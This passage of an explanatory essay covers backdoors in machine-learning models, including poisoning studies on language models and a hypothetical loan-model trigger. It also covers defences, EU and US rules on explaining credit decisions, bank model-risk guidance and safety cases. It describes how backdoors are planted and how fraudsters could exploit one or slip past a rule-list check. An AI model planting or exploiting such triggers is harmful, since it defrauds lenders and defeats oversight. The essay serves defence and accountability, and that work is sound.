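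None of these results covers an ordinary language model. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues that extends to language models, using a technique for scrambling programs so that nobody can read them. The construction is far too slow for practical use, and the backdoor-free models it is compared with must also contain scrambled programs, so a buyer could refuse any model that contains them.

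The proofs also don't show that poisoned data can create an undetectable backdoor. In every construction in the table, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker whose only influence is through the labels of poisoned examples can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender with as many labelled examples to learn. If training on the poisoned examples produces a network that recognises triggers, then the training procedure can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many of these as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get a working copy of the rule.

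Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

However, the defender needs examples already labelled as triggered or not, which an auditor usually doesn't have before the first attack. Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, so a poisoned backdoor might still be hard to detect.

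### Defences that don't require finding the backdoor

The bank could check how Snoogle trained the network. Cryptographic proofs can show that a company ran a given algorithm on given data, but such a proof wouldn't stop the Fourier backdoor, which changes only the random numbers used in training. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers, or generate them jointly with several parties, at least one of them honest. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The bank must also be able to specify the algorithm, and many customers hire a company because they can't do that themselves.

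Further training is a less dependable defense against backdoors. The 2022 paper proves that anyone can convert a network into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A customer who tried to retrain it would at least notice that it wasn't changing.

The bank could also run the model on several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This cancels a backdoor that depends on changes much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use larger changes. More noise also makes ordinary answers less accurate.

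In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to remove backdoors with a mathematical guarantee. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They build on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and it is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, you pick a random number $u$, use the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then use it to add the two results, which cancels out $u$. All three answers are right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$), so if you repeat this 101 times with new random numbers, the majority answer is wrong about 1% of the time. An attacker may have chosen $x$ and $y$ because the program gets their sum wrong, but you never use the program to add them directly.

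The same idea works on a suspect model if the true labels are close to a weighted sum of the inputs. To label an input that an attacker may have chosen, the defender picks two random points on a line with that input and extrapolates from the model's answers at those points. Repeating this and taking the median of the results removes the effect of occasional bad answers. Each point is random on its own, so the model is probably right there. If it were often wrong at random points, it would have failed its accuracy test. The defender doesn't need the model's weights or any new labelled data.

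But extending the line magnifies small errors. With 100 inputs, the basic theorem guarantees an answer within 1 unit only if the model is normally accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit. The team reduces this magnification when the noise in the true labels is harmless, and proves similar results for polynomials. For tasks with yes-or-no inputs, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve, they can produce a whole clean model. They use the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimate their weights from fresh labelled data.

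All these guarantees have conditions. The defender must first confirm that the model is accurate, which is easy. The inputs must be spread evenly over a known range, and the true labels must be close to one of the simple kinds of function. The defender often can't check this last condition and has to assume it.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if the labels follow no pattern, querying the suspect model is no better than collecting labelled examples and training a new one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves a related limit for attacks that must work on a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending a model is exactly as hard as learning the task from scratch. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible for types of model complex enough to contain scrambled programs.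 The removal guarantees also don't yet extend to image classifiers or language models, because the pixels of a photograph and the words of a sentence are far from evenly spread.

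## What must a deployer show besides accuracy?

A deployer is a company or public body that uses a model in its own work, such as a bank that uses one to decide on loans. Besides scoring well on tests, the deployer must give reasons to people the model turns down, so that they can challenge the decision. It must also assure everyone who depends on the model that the model has no hidden failure, even on inputs that nobody has sent yet. European and American law both require reasons for credit decisions. The rules on assurance are vaguer, and the main European ones don't apply until December 2027.

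### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's network rejects a woman's application for a €10,000 loan. The bank runs the network again on altered copies of her application and finds that it rejected her because of her existing debts. Her debt payments are 45% of her income, and at 35%, with everything else unchanged, the network would have approved the loan. The bank tells her this, so she can check the figure or pay off some debt before she applies again.

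Suppose also that the company that trained the network, like Snoogle in the cryptographers' example, planted a backdoor that makes the network approve any application whose requested amount ends in certain digits. The woman's amount didn't end in those digits, so the backdoor played no part in her refusal and the bank's explanation is still correct. But anyone who knows the digits can use the bank's model to borrow money they won't repay.

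Another bank may have a network with no hidden failure and still refuse an applicant because of an error in his data. It trained the network on data it had checked, kept control of the weights, and paid independent experts to test the network on other lenders' customers. A clerk then types an applicant's monthly income as €2,400 instead of €4,200, and the network refuses him, as it should refuse anyone with that income and his debts. The bank tells him only that his score was too low. Even the bank's excellent evidence about the model would not reveal the typing error, and he has no reason to look for one unless he knows that the decision depended on his income.

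### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

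Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains that, under a 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a company that only calculates scores can't argue that the lender makes the decision.

In a case from Austria, the Court explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B). D&B told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. In 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that CK was entitled to more information, and CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying D&B had already done enough, although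 D&B had provided nothing new since the ruling.

CK took the city to court, and the Vienna judges found clear signs that D&B's account was false. D&B had told CK that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. An expert advised the judges that CK needed at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check this, D&B should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The judges asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

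In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU held that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation isn't enough. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the company must provide the explanation even if its model is complicated. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the Vienna judges confirm that D&B's actual assessment differed from the one it reported, D&B must also explain the difference.

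The words "actually applied" matter for deep networks, because a feature attribution can look convincing without matching the network's calculation. The kind of explanation the Court suggested is easier to verify, because anyone with access to the bank's network can set the woman's debts to 35% of her income and see whether the answer changes. But the bank still chooses which change to report. A higher income or a smaller loan might also have led to approval, so a bank that would rather not discuss one factor can report another.

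If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides case by case how much the customer may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. In the EU, a company that keeps its formula secret, as the maker of COMPAS does, therefore can't withhold it from the authorities as a trade secret.

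These rules are under review. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that the member states had agreed their position on a package that would amend the GDPR. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The original proposal would have weakened the rule on automated decisions, but the campaign group EDRi reported earlier, in *The Digital Omnibus*, that a draft from the member states' discussions no longer contained that change.

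The GDPR right covers only decisions without real human involvement. The EU's AI Act adds a wider right, which the European Commission's *Article 86* sets out. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if an employee makes the final choice. High-risk uses include credit assessment, hiring and education. The person affected can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR would still govern a fully automated refusal.

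It isn't clear when people can start to use Article 86. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026 didn't postpone it. But they postponed the section that defines high-risk systems, so that section won't apply to credit assessment until 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

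American lenders have a narrower duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons, but doesn't have to describe how the model works or what would have changed the result. Failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason under Regulation B, so the second bank's letter would be unlawful in the United States.

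The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how this duty applies to AI. In May 2022, it confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). A commentary on JD Supra adds that lenders therefore can't defend themselves by claiming not to understand their own methods. In September 2023, the CFPB added that lenders may not pick a reason from its sample forms if that reason doesn't accurately reflect why they refused credit (CFPB, 2023). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) notes that this applies even when the real factors would surprise the customer, for example because the model used data that isn't normally in a credit file.

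The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). This removed the Bureau's interpretation but didn't change the Act or Regulation B, neither of which has an exception for complex models. Venable, a law firm, expects private lawsuits and enforcement by federal and state authorities to keep shaping what lenders must do (*CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, 2025). A lender that stops giving specific reasons could still lose in court, though it now faces less risk from the Bureau.

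### What the AI Act requires besides accuracy

Explaining one refusal gives no assurance about the decision on the next application. Article 15 of the AI Act deals with assurance and applies to providers of high-risk systems. A provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use, so a bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how its accuracy was measured. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from its surroundings, and must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against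 poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and adversarial examples.

The law now recognises backdoors as a separate problem from low accuracy. But the provider has to publish a figure only for accuracy, and the words "where appropriate" leave a lot of room for judgement. The duty is also written for attacks by outsiders, so it fits less well when the provider itself plants the backdoor, as Snoogle did. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues found shortcomings in these provisions and problems in applying them. They hope that technical standards will close the gap between the legal terms and what machine-learning researchers can measure.

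Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the duties. Article 15 will apply to credit scoring, hiring and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety laws.

Even then, the high-risk rules won't apply to a system that was on the market or in use before those dates unless its design later changes significantly. A bank could start using a credit model in November 2027 and keep it for years without having to show that it meets Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

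The amendments also confirm that a system can alternatively count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it complies with the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products and has a declaration of conformity that covers the relevant requirements. How carefully anyone checks such systems for backdoors will depend on how authorities apply the product law to model weights.

### Guidance for banks and medical devices

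American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued with two other agencies, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes three parts of validating a model:

- conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense
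- outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what later happened
- ongoing monitoring, which checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change

The regulators call for "effective challenge", in which independent experts with the authority to force changes question the model throughout its life. They accept that a bank may not be able to judge some models by their theory, and suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models instead. If a vendor keeps its code or data secret, the bank should still learn how the model works and check its performance. The regulators also warn that an accurate, well-designed model can be risky if misused, as with the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk.

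These checks would catch some shortcuts, since a model that relies on one may fail when a bank tests it on later years or other groups of customers. They are much less likely to catch a backdoor. Outcomes analysis compares decisions with their results, so it can reveal a backdoor only after somebody has used the trigger, and an expert who judges a network's design won't see a rule hidden in its weights.

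The guidance is also weaker than its detail suggests. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about such models.

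In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance recommending that makers of AI medical devices test them on data independent of the training data, report results for relevant groups of patients and plan how to monitor performance after sale. The guidance lists data poisoning among the security threats to consider. The agency also allows makers to get planned updates authorised in advance if they describe the changes and how they will test them. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act may end up applying only partly to medical devices. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it can limit the Act's requirements because a product's own safety law already gives at least equal protection.

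### What deployers can do

No single measure covers every kind of hidden failure, so a careful deployer combines several.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on data from other places and periods | Shortcuts that work only in the original data | Shortcuts that work everywhere, and most backdoors |
| An inherently interpretable model, where one is accurate enough | Shortcuts and strange rules that a reader can spot | Rules that look sensible but aren't |
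| Records of the training data and of every version of the weights | Poisoning and tampering, which investigators can then trace | Changes that nobody investigates |
| Comparison with a trusted original | Backdoors that somebody added to a copy | Backdoors already in the original |
| Limits on what an agent may do | Serious damage from any failure, known or unknown | Damage within the agent's permissions |
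| Monitoring in use | Distribution shift, and attacks already under way | The first triggered input |

An interpretable model is the obvious choice for the loan bank if it is accurate enough. The model's inputs are columns such as income and debt, and Rudin found that simple models often do as well as complex ones on this kind of data. The bank could read the reason for each refusal directly from the model, and a rule about the final digits of the requested amount would be hard to hide. An interpretable model is also the only measure in the table that helps much with both reasons and assurance.

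A bank that prefers a network can monitor its results, but defaults are a slow and noisy signal. Suppose it makes 20,000 loans a year, of which 3%, or 600, normally go unpaid. If fraudsters use the backdoor to take out 50 loans of €10,000 and repay none, the total rises to about 650. Chance alone makes the yearly number vary with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{20{,}000\times 0.03\times 0.97}\approx 24$$

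The extra 50 are therefore about two standard deviations, and the bank could easily mistake them for a slightly bad year. It will already have lent the €500,000 by the time it notices the missed payments.

The bank would do better to run a short rule list alongside the network and have an employee review every loan that the network approves but the list would refuse. This check would immediately flag a triggered application from someone with no income. Fraudsters who knew about the check could get past it by submitting only applications that the list would narrowly accept, but those applicants are more likely to repay.

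Deployers that buy models need evidence from their suppliers. Zeng and colleagues recommend asking which original model the product comes from, how the supplier changed it and what audits it has passed. They warn that popularity is no evidence of safety, as the fake privacy tool on Hugging Face showed. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, providers of high-risk systems will have a stronger claim to such evidence, because their suppliers will have to agree in writing what information and technical access to provide. Many free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement.

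With AI agents, the priority is to limit the damage a backdoor can do, because current detectors miss some backdoors and raise many false alarms. Zeng and colleagues advise keeping passwords, sensitive files and production systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them, and logging its commands, file changes and network connections. They suggest that suppliers test their agent platforms with deliberately backdoored models, in addition to testing for prompt injection. This checks whether the permissions and logs would work if a backdoor went undetected.

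Some banks are also trying to monitor the internal workings of models. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) describes a method that analysts at Barclays developed using mechanistic interpretability.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation use safety cases to show whether their measures are enough together, which a list of the measures doesn't show. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases for its models.

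To address backdoors, a deployer might argue in a safety case that the developer controlled the training data, that nobody changed the weights afterwards, that a detector found nothing, and that the agent's permissions would limit the harm if the other three claims were wrong. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately, which is much harder to do with an accuracy figure alone.

Combined checks give stronger evidence when they fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of backdoors. If their failures are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of backdoors get past all three. But if all three rely on seeing the model respond to a trigger, and nobody tries the right trigger, the same 20% may get past every one. A safety case should explain why its pieces of evidence are unlikely to fail together. A developer that writes its own safety case also has an interest in the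 conclusion, so the case needs something like the banks' "effective challenge" from people who can stop a release.

### Do explanation duties only produce paperwork?

Critics can object that companies can meet a duty to explain without helping people understand the decision. They may choose whatever wording satisfies the regulator, and when the model is a deep network, they may not know the real reason themselves. The Austrian case supports this objection. D&B gave an explanation that apparently contradicted its own assessment, and the City of Vienna accepted it. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years after the 2019 ruling, and the dispute over a €10 contract then had to go back to Vienna. In the United States, DSNews describes the concern that lenders choose the reasons in their notices from a checklist instead of finding out why they refused.

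Even a false explanation gives the customer something to challenge. CK could show that D&B's account didn't fit the refusal only because D&B had to provide one. The CJEU also made empty explanations riskier, since an explanation must now describe what the company actually did, and the authorities can see the secret parts. Complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining its decisions, so a lender that can't explain its network has a reason to choose a model it can explain.

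This reply is persuasive only if somebody checks the explanations. D&B's statement about equal weighting was hard to test without its formula. An authority with access to the first bank's network could test the claim about the woman's debts in a few seconds.
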